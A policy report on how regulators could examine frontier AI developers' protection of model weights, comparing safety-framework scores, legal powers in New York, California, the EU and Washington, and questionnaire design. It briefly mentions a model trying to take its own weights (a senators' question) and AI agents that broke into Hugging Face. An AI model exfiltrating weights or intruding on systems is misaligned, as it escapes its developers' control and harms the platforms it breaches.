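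These are not security scores, since most of the criteria concern other matters, such as how much risk a company will accept and who makes the decisions. Security measures have a score of their own, and it varied from 0% to 74%:

| Company | Score for security measures | What the framework contained |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | Nearly three pages on security, naming specific encryption standards |
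| Microsoft | 49% | Specific measures tied to the capability of high-risk models |
| Anthropic | 40% | Details for a lower security tier, but only broad aims for the next one |
| OpenAI | 40% | Details for models of "High" capability, but not for "Critical" ones |
| Meta | 10% | Little description of measures |
| Naver | 0% | No security measures |
| xAI | 0% | A statement that it had appropriate security standards, without details |

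On this scale, 0% means that a document does not address the criterion. The zeros for xAI and Naver are therefore good evidence about what their policies cover, but very weak evidence about how well their systems are defended. Amazon's 74% has the same limitation, because its three pages on security do not show that every team follows the practices they describe.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices that it documents in little detail can score below a weaker company that documents more. They argue that companies should publish these commitments, so a low score still reflects a failing. This is reasonable for information about who can halt a model's release, which a company could publish safely. It is less convincing for security details, some of which a careful company would keep from attackers.

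The results also depend heavily on which part of security a criterion covers. On whether a company had set out how secure a model must be once it reaches a given capability, Meta scored 75% and OpenAI 10%. On the security measures themselves, OpenAI scored 40% and Meta 10%. An examiner would want both Meta's written goal and OpenAI's list of controls from each company, along with evidence that the controls achieve the goal. The frameworks had little such evidence. Amazon scored highest for it, with 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned having outsiders confirm that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25%.

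Wording also affects the scores. A company that says it "may" take a measure gets less credit than one that says it "will", so cautious legal drafting could lower a company's score without any change to its systems. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The paper discloses a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, write its framework. G42 came third overall and had the highest score, 90%, for stating how secure its models must be.

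Other scorecards rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the tracker AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They say the rankings differ because other scorecards also count research output and reports on individual models. Some scorecards share sources, so agreement between them is not always independent confirmation. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel decided the grades.

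Those grades are the closest the index comes to a security result. Anthropic received a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without a published framework received a D− or an F. The panel also considered risk analysis and governance, so none of these is a grade for security alone. It credited Google DeepMind for linking its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels.

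The institute's comparison of the frameworks is probably more useful to an examiner than its grades. The institute found that OpenAI's framework calls for regular independent audits of security controls for high-capability models. Anthropic has committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of how well those procedures worked. The institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. An examiner could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the resulting reports, and ask the other three whether they commission security audits that their frameworks don't mention.

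## Choosing the firms and securing the power to make them answer

The SEC could inspect the records of any registered broker or adviser. No body that might examine AI developers' security today has such broad power over them. Most can demand only particular filings or written answers, while the European Union's AI Office can also test the models.

| Who could ask | Whom they can ask | What they can demand | Penalty for refusing | Position in December 2026 |
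|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT office | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Filings listed in the RAISE Act, and possibly further reports under a new rule | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to register | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's emergency services office and Attorney General | Developers above the same thresholds | Similar filings | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
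| EU AI Office | Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | Documents, information and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most companies doing business in the US | Written answers to specific questions | Court orders and daily fines | Available; used on AI companies in 2024 and 2025 |
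| US Commerce Department | Developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Answers on training, tests and the security of model weights | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Programme ended in January 2025 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Six companies | Whatever each company's contract allows | None | Companies due to hire them by 31 December 2026 |

### New York's RAISE Act

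New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote much of it in March 2026. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer it within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DFS is a promising agency to conduct security examinations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that DFS has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. DFS has also questioned many firms at once about the SolarWinds compromise.

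The thresholds are in New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A frontier model is a general AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers:

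- They must register with DIGIT, disclose their main owners, name three contacts and renew the statement every two years. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have registered.
- They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to cover how they protect unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders.
- Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, they must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

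All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the National Law Review (2026), the quarterly summaries are due within 30 days of the quarter's end, so one for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

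DIGIT will therefore receive many documents, but the Act, as published by the New York State Senate, gives it no power to inspect or audit a developer, interview its staff or subpoena its records. The three contacts are responsible for receiving DIGIT's inquiries, but no clause requires the company to answer them. A company that blacks out parts of its published framework must keep the full version for five years, but the Act doesn't require it to show DIGIT that version.

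In the statute, the department assesses developers only in the sense of charging them a share of its costs. Official announcements can give a different impression. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, describes an office that will "assess large frontier developers".

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included an annual audit by an independent third party and a right for the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division to see unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text includes neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the Attorney General's role changed to align the law with California's.

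DIGIT could still try to base a common questionnaire on the registration requirement. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires each statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reads this as letting DFS ask for more than the items listed. Security questions on the registration form would reach every large developer on the same terms. But the listed items are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could argue that the office may require only information of that kind. The penalty is also weak. At $1,000 a day, a company that refused to comply for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

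The power to make rules is a firmer basis. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and gives the sharing of "plans and protocols" as one example. DFS would have to publish a draft and take comments first. Once the rule took effect, a large developer that failed to file would probably face the Attorney General's penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million, because these apply to documents that the Act requires. The rule could require supporting records along with the answers, such as the log of who had access to model weights on a given date. The clause would be harder to read as granting a right to enter a company's offices or test its systems.

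DIGIT could also ask developers to answer voluntarily. The Act penalises large developers for materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This seems to cover voluntary answers. The penalty would discourage lying, but it would also give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against answering.

The Attorney General can also subpoena records under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law when investigating repeated fraud or illegality, and on 17 November 2026 she announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement. But using an investigator's subpoena for a sweep would make companies much less candid. DFS also has general investigative powers, but the legislature designed them for financial products and services, and it is unclear how far they apply to a company that only develops AI.

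The office is also very new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the governor announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. DFS staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more people would join, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and could give DIGIT technical expertise that a small office would struggle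 to hire.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court suspended the Act during an examination, DIGIT would lose whatever power it had to insist on the remaining answers.

Two New York legislators have proposed a stronger law, though it has not been enacted. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that their bill would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes annual outside audits, a senior officer's certification of each filing, and fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later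 ones. A first offender that refused to comply for 30 days could be fined $30 million, a significant sum even for a large developer.

### Powers in other states, Europe and Washington

California's SB 53 has the same thresholds as the RAISE Act and requires nearly the same documents. Its main advantage for a security examiner is that it protects whistleblowers, which the New York law does not. But the responsible state agency lacks DFS's broad rulemaking power, so California would probably need new legislation before it could require answers to a security questionnaire. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of safety compliance. These audits could supply verified information on each company, though not necessarily answers that can be compared across companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three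 states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest set of powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack, so an examination can check whether they meet a legal duty. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company for failing to answer or for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this.

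The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. They apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so the office could send the same security questions to all the leading developers. However, the articles on evaluation concern the model and do not mention inspecting offices or data centres. An evaluator with access to a model can learn what it does and how easily someone can misuse it, but very little about how many employees could copy its weights.

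In the United States, the FTC is probably best placed to send a questionnaire soon. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing about their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It has used this power with AI companies twice. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and it published a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. Both studies used the method that a sweep needs, though neither was about the security of model weights.

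Federal agencies usually need approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more parties. The FTC can avoid that step by questioning no more than nine companies, which is enough to cover all the leading American developers and a few cloud hosts. If a company does not answer, the FTC can ask a court to order it to. After 30 days' notice of default, the company also owes a fine for each further day, but the fine is only $100 before adjustment for inflation, so the court order matters more. The main limitation of section 6(b) is that it produces written reports, which the FTC could not test without other powers or the companies' consent.

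The closest American precedent on security itself was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to cover the physical and digital protection of the training process, who possessed the model weights and how the company secured them. The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The department appears to have published no results from the survey, so other examiners cannot build on the answers. Another administration could start a similar survey if Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act.

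Congressional committees have so far mostly sent AI companies letters, but they can also issue subpoenas. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers promising investigations of AI companies, among many other subjects. From January 2027, a committee could compel answers to a common questionnaire. It would have few technical staff to check them, and companies might reasonably worry that members would read sensitive answers aloud at a hearing.

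### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control and commits the companies to using external auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

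The accord has no legal force, so a court could not punish a company for breaking its promise by hiring no auditor or giving its auditor very little access. The FTC might treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive, but that would require a separate case. The accord could still help a sweep, which would need no new law if all six auditors agreed to use the same security questions and the companies let them pool the answers.

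One published objection is that the accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, their independence or the depth of their audits. The critic's firm sells such audits and could gain from requirements it already meets, but the objection is fair because a company free to choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one. The schedule makes this worse because auditors hired by the end of December will begin before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so at first they may have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

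The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains more broadly that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, pursues the same goal differently. The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved poor. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, welcomed the bill when two House members introduced it in July. Licensing would answer the objection about auditors' qualifications, but it would not by itself produce comparable results, because the bill's supporters want verifiers to compete partly by developing different methods.

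### Deciding which firms are in

A state agency can compel answers only from the companies its law covers, whereas the FTC can choose which companies to compel. An examiner that cannot choose whom to compel can still invite other companies to take part, so it should first decide which companies hold something worth stealing.

A compute threshold selects companies by the scale of their models. It works well for finding companies that spend heavily on training, but outsiders rarely know how many operations a training run used, so the examiner depends on the company's own count. Capability can also spread to smaller models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and gets much of its ability with far less computing. An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE bill counted models distilled from frontier models as frontier models, but the final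 Act has no such provision. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold.

Revenue is easier to verify because companies already have accountants and auditors for it. A revenue threshold also spares small companies a burden they may not be able to carry. But a company with little revenue may still have built something worth stealing. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without releasing a product. New York's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 will not count as large until January 2028. By then it may have trained several more models.

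The RAISE Act requires very little of frontier developers below that threshold. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, meaning when they make it available to others, so a developer that uses its models only internally need not publish one. They must also report critical incidents, but the Act provides for civil penalties only against large developers. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would close much of this gap by covering any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Spending is a better test than revenue for a security examination because it reflects how much a thief would save by stealing the models.

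Small, secretive laboratories are therefore worth including, probably early on. They may have only a few dozen people with access to their weights, which helps their security, but they may also have no dedicated security staff. They can answer the same questionnaire as larger firms as long as its questions are about what happens in practice and don't assume a large organisation. For example, a laboratory can report how many employees are able to copy the weights whether it has 40 employees or 4,000.

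A named list avoids arguments about measurement, but someone has to choose the names. Only four of the Frontier Model Forum's members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are also among the six companies that Reuters listed under the White House accord. The accord list leaves out Amazon and Microsoft but includes Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. An examination of "the six leading companies" could therefore miss Microsoft or xAI, depending on the list used. A sensible compromise would include every company above a spending or compute threshold and let the examiner add others, publishing the reasons for each addition.

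Cloud hosts are a harder case. Developers often keep weights on computers run by another company, whose staff may be able to reach the machines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only host, license or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be covered, but only for the models they train themselves. An examiner who asked Microsoft only about its own models would not learn how it protects OpenAI's. Companies that rent out computing power without training frontier models would not be covered at all.

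The FTC could send hosts their own orders. Hosts would need some extra questions, but those on access to weights should match the developers' so that the examiner can compare both firms' answers about the same arrangement. An examiner limited to developers would have to ask each one for the access terms in its hosting contract and its evidence that the host complies. Any examiner would have to do the same for smaller suppliers, because there are too many to examine them all.

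A law may cover foreign developers and still be hard to enforce against them. The RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. But a Chinese company with no American staff or assets could ignore a penalty, and its government might forbid it to answer questions about its security. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their weights, so for those models the examiner would do better to ask how they protect customers' data and training methods than how they prevent theft of the weights. Including such companies voluntarily would still be useful, provided the summary separates their answers from those of companies that had to respond.

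### When there are only five or six firms

Unlike the SEC, an examiner of frontier developers can examine every firm. It should do so, because if there are six companies, skipping one would miss a sixth of the field and perhaps the easiest target. If four of the six keep weights on a separate network, that figure describes the whole group on that date, so it has no sampling error. Vague questions and false answers can still cause errors, which tests of statistical significance do not reduce.

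A refusal weakens the findings far more in a small sample of AI developers than it would in a large sample. The SEC can replace a broker that cannot take part with a similar one, but there is no substitute for OpenAI. If five of six companies report a particular control and the sixth refuses to answer, the true share is either 83% or 100%, and the sixth may well have refused because it lacks the control. With two refusals and four positive answers, the share could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. No statistical correction would be credible, because the companies that answered are a poor guide to those that refused.

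This also gives each company bargaining power. A company that knows the examination cannot succeed without it can ask for narrower questions or more time, and the others will want the same. To guard against this, the examiner can set the terms in writing before approaching anyone and offer them to all the companies on the same day. Where the law permits, it can also announce in advance that it will name any company that refuses. This is a mild sanction, but a developer that sells to banks and governments may find a refusal awkward to explain. An examiner that can issue compulsory orders has less need to negotiate, which is the main practical reason to prefer the FTC or the EU AI Office to auditors who rely on voluntary cooperation for a first round.

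The companies' lawyers could also agree on how to read a difficult question before any company answers. Several of the companies already exchange security information through the Frontier Model Forum. If the question is unclear, a shared reading makes the answers easier to compare, but the companies may agree on the reading that reveals the least. An examiner can reduce this risk by taking queries itself and sending every company the same written clarification.

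Examiners may also know less than the people they examine. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that independent experts need the same kind of technical background as company researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them". As an example, he cited an investigation into AI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Outside researchers had limited information and only a few days to investigate. Snyder supports the bill that would create licensed examiners, but finding qualified ones would be difficult because most people who understand how a frontier developer stores and moves its weights work for such a developer or have recently left one.

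Former employees of AI developers have useful expertise, but they may go easy on old colleagues or hope to return. An agency that examines thousands of firms can assign such a person elsewhere, but one that examines six may have to keep its best expert away from a sixth of the work, or more if the person has worked at several of the companies. It can instead draw on security specialists from banking, cloud computing or intelligence agencies, who know how intruders behave even if they have never trained a model. Much of an examiner's work, such as judging who can read a file and whether anyone checks the logs, requires expertise in security more than in AI.

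## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Answers are comparable if two firms with the same arrangements would give the same answer. Sending every firm the same words does not guarantee this, and a set of letters from the US Senate helps show why. On 29 April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks sent nine AI companies the same nine questions about Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, lists the recipients as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. These are all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, plus xAI and two young laboratories that a revenue threshold might miss.

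In the standard text of the letter, the senators ask for written responses by 26 May, which gave the companies just under four weeks. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, an early report on the letters, gives the deadline as 20 May, but the senators' text is the better authority. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, contains no replies, and none of the companies appears to have published one.

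### What the nine questions invite

| | What the senators asked about | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access | Description |
| 2 | Insider weaknesses that AI companies share, and the most important remedies | Opinion about the industry |
| 3 | Whether the company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights and other sensitive insights against Chinese attackers, and what it would need if not | Opinion about itself |
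| 4 | How many people have privileged access to weights, and how the number has changed | Number |
| 5 | How many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many have that access, and how the number has changed | Number |
| 6 | Which roles are closed to Chinese nationals, which are the most sensitive, and how the company protects those | List and description |
| 7 | Policy on telling the US government that a foreign-linked actor may have obtained weights or other sensitive information | Policy |
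| 8 | Policy on telling the government that one of the company's own models tried to take weights or otherwise threatened national security | Policy |
| 9 | What help the company would like from the government | Suggestions |

Replies to Question 3, the one a senator most wants answered, would be very hard to compare. Chinese attackers range from criminals to a state agency with a thousand specialists, and a company could honestly say yes about the former and no about the latter. The question also covers two kinds of asset, and a developer might guard its weights well while its researchers discuss training methods in a chat system that half the company can read. Because the question is about what the company believes, a confident firm with poor security would look better than a candid one with good security. A "no" would still be useful, since few companies would volunteer it. To get comparable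 answers, an examiner could instead ask when a hired team, starting with an ordinary employee's access, last tried to copy the weights and how far it got.

Companies will also answer questions 1, 2 and 9 with essays, though this matters less for questions 2 and 9. If five companies independently named the same shared weakness, the examiner would have a good lead even without figures to tabulate. Question 1 is more likely to get a general description like the one South Korea's privacy regulator received from OpenAI.

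Question 4 asks for a number, but companies could count differently because the letter does not define "direct or indirect privileged access" or "weight-adjacent assets", or say whether contractors and a cloud host's staff count. It also asks how the number has changed "over time" without giving a starting date, so one company could go back to 2023 and another could report only the last quarter.

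The two notification questions are better drafted. They apply when a company "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that something has happened, so a company cannot answer only for confirmed cases. Each also ends with "If there is not a notification policy, please state so and explain why", which makes it harder for a company to hide that it has no policy. However, question 7 covers only Chinese or other foreign-linked actors. A company seldom knows at first who broke in, so a policy that applies only once it has identified a foreign actor could delay the report by months. Neither question asks which agency the company would tell or how quickly. Both ask only about policy, which the SEC's second sweep found to be a poor guide to practice.

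None of the nine questions asks whether the developer has been compromised. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI could have answered all nine questions truthfully and in full without mentioning the breach.

Banks has since proposed a law that would fill this gap for some companies. He and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would require large AI suppliers to the Defense Department to report known or suspected material incidents affecting the security of their models, including espionage, theft and sabotage. It covers companies that have or seek at least $100 million in AI contracts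 with the department, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

### The questions about nationality

The senators explained why they asked about Chinese nationals. Earlier in 2026, a jury had convicted a former Google employee, a Chinese national, of stealing information about the company's AI. The letter also cites an April 2025 report, which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and that people with family or financial ties to the mainland are especially exposed to pressure. On this view, an employee may be coerced, and an employer that does not know who is exposed cannot protect the employee or its models. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told Congress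 that the ministry would now be looking at frontier model companies (Defense One, 2026).

Other senators have made a stronger version of the argument about government laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, eleven of them asked for an outright ban, arguing that vetting is inadequate because Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence services.

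One objection to question 6, which asks companies to list roles closed to Chinese nationals, is legal. Federal law generally forbids employers to treat workers differently because of their national origin, with exceptions for some national security requirements. A company that lists such roles might be describing a restriction that the law requires or admitting to discrimination, and its lawyers would draft the answer with that risk in mind. Export law sometimes makes nationality relevant. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Companies therefore have a lawful reason to know some employees' nationality, but that does not justify a general bar.

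The other objection is that nationality is a poor predictor of risk. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), by the head of an Asian American civil rights group, reviews the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter Chinese espionage. Almost 90% of the defendants in the department's press releases were of Asian descent, but only 19 of the 77 cases MIT Technology Review examined included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Star's *US visa system ‘rolls out red carpet’ for Chinese spies* (2026) reports a separate study of cases under that act from 1996 to 2020, which found that about one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. These figures suggest that investigators who start from a person's background accuse many innocent people, though they do not measure how often Chinese nationals steal secrets.

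Question 5 also measures the senators' concern poorly. The pressure they describe works through relatives and money in China. A count of Chinese nationals leaves out an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai and includes a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. The letter also doesn't ask for total staff numbers, so if one company reported 300 Chinese nationals and another 30, the difference might reflect only their size and where they recruit. Recruitment from China is extensive. Just Security cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China.

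Nationality is also a blunt criterion for access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security reports that the company could not screen users by nationality, and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

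Just Security proposes vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against official lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons or hacking would have their contacts with certain countries reviewed, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. American rules on military technology already use this kind of contacts test for some transfers, although they also include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

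Some legislators have taken a similar approach. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's AI contractors that would sort risks by role, function and sensitivity of access. It does not mention nationality. Banks himself urged the Pentagon in October to find out which assets developers consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access to them, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

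An examiner can get most of the information the senators wanted by asking how many people in the most sensitive group have not yet had a review of foreign contacts. That number covers everyone who might come under pressure, regardless of nationality, and the company can act on it. Where export law depends on nationality, the examiner can ask separately whether the company has the licences it needs.

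The examiner should also ask whether any law prevented a background check. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a California law on background reports can stop companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because employees can request copies of the reports. A gap in a company's vetting may therefore be partly due to the law.

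### Choosing the form of each question

A good definition describes what someone can do rather than their job title, because an "infrastructure engineer" may be able to copy everything at one company and nothing at another. It should also cover borderline cases, since companies will disagree about those. The draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* from Representative Moran's office would similarly require the government to describe clearly what developers must report and to minimize ambiguity and duplication.

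Even a question that asks for a simple count has to define what to count. The number of accounts can differ from the number of people with access, because one engineer may have five accounts and 20 people may share one. A developer that runs a model on 1,000 machines could report one copy of the weights, 1,000 copies, or one for each data centre.

The questionnaire should give a single date for anything that exists continuously, such as permissions, and a period for events, such as copying or training sessions. Both should fall before the companies learn of the examination, so that none of them can improve its figures first. If the letters go out in January 2027, the companies could count permissions as of 30 September 2026 and events over the 12 months to that date. A second count for September 2025 would show the trend that the senators wanted.

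Fixed options are easier to compare than free text, provided they describe facts. "Daily", "monthly" and "less often" work better than "regularly". The company should have to choose an option before adding any comment. Otherwise it may write paragraphs instead of ticking options, as OpenAI did in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Free text is better where the examiner does not yet know the range of practice, as with AI agents. The examiner can then turn the first round's answers into options for the next.

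Branching, which means choosing a firm's next questions based on its last answer, spares firms irrelevant questions, but one wrong "no" can make a firm skip questions that do apply to it. For example, a company might say that contractors cannot access its model weights because it does not think of its cloud host as a contractor, and so skip ten questions about outside access. It is safer to branch on a fact that is hard to misread, such as whether another company owns any of the computers that hold the weights.

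Every question also needs separate answers for "no", "not known" and "not applicable". Suppose an examiner asks six developers whether a cloud host's staff opened a file containing weights during the year. One says yes and two say no. Two do not know because they have no logs from the host, and the question does not apply to the sixth because it owns all its computers. A form with only "yes" and "no" might show one yes and five noes, although the staff could have opened such files at one to three of the five developers that use a host. Not knowing is itself a weakness, so the form should include follow-up questions about why a developer lacks the information and when it could get it.

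The questionnaire should specify the record that supports each answer, preferably one that already exists rather than one the company would write for the examination. Some records would help a thief, so the form can keep them separate from the main answers, much as Jackson's amendment provides for an unclassified report with a classified annex.

Finally, a named officer, normally the head of security, should sign the questionnaire and attach a list of who supplied each answer. The officer would certify that the answers are complete and accurate after reasonable enquiry, and that the company really does not know where it says so. Without that last assurance, a cautious officer might hedge every answer. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill from Banks and Gillibrand would require contractors to renew such a certificate at least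 every 90 days. That is probably too often for a long questionnaire, but it would suit a few figures that change quickly, such as the number of people with access to weights.

Before sending out the questionnaire, the examiner can test it on a smaller developer outside the group. Two of that developer's employees answer separately, and any question they answer differently probably needs rewording.

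### Rewriting the privileged-access question

Consider two invented developers. Alder owns its data centres, while Birch rents computers from a cloud company. Both answer the senators' fourth question honestly:

- Alder: "212 people have direct or indirect access, down from about 300 last year."
- Birch: "38 people have privileged access. The number has remained stable as we have grown."

Alder and Birch counted different groups of people, so Alder's figure for access to its weights, which is more than five times Birch's, can't be compared directly with it. Alder counted everyone who could obtain the weights, including researchers who would first need a manager's approval. Birch counted only its own employees with permanent permission. A better version of the question would read as follows.

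> On 30 September 2026, how many people could read, copy or change the weights of the model that took you the most computing to train, whether or not you had released it? Give the same figures for 30 September 2025. Count each person once, in the first group that fits: (A) people who could do so at any time with permissions they already had; (B) people who could give themselves permission without anyone's approval, for example because they controlled accounts, encryption keys or the computers running the model; (C) people who could do so only after someone else approved. Give separate figures for your employees and for everyone else, including contractors and your cloud host's staff. Count everyone who knew the password of a shared account, and anyone who could make an AI agent or other program read, copy or change the weights for them. Treat copies saved during training and compressed copies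 as part of the model. Leave out people who could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Leave out a host's employee only if a technical control, and not just a promise in a contract, would have stopped that person. If a host will not give you a figure, enter "not known" and attach your request. Attach the permission lists you took the numbers from.

The new answers, for September 2026, might look like this:

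| | Alder: employees | Alder: others | Birch: employees | Birch: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. At any time | 30 | 4 | 38 | 9 |
| B. Could give themselves permission | 48 | 12 | 17 | 52 |
| C. Only after approval | 118 | 0 | 85 | 6 |
| Total | 196 | 16 | 140 | 67 |

The totals are now 212 for Alder and 207 for Birch, so the large gap came from the wording. The order also changes for the groups that matter most, with 116 people at Birch and 94 at Alder able to obtain the weights without anyone's approval. Most of the difference comes from the 52 outsiders in group B, nearly all of whom work for the cloud host. Birch can now ask the host to restrict those people's access, or it can adopt encryption that keeps them out.

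If the host had refused to give a figure, and all 52 were its staff, Birch would have reported "at least 155" and marked the rest as not known. The examiner would then know not to rank Birch ahead of Alder.

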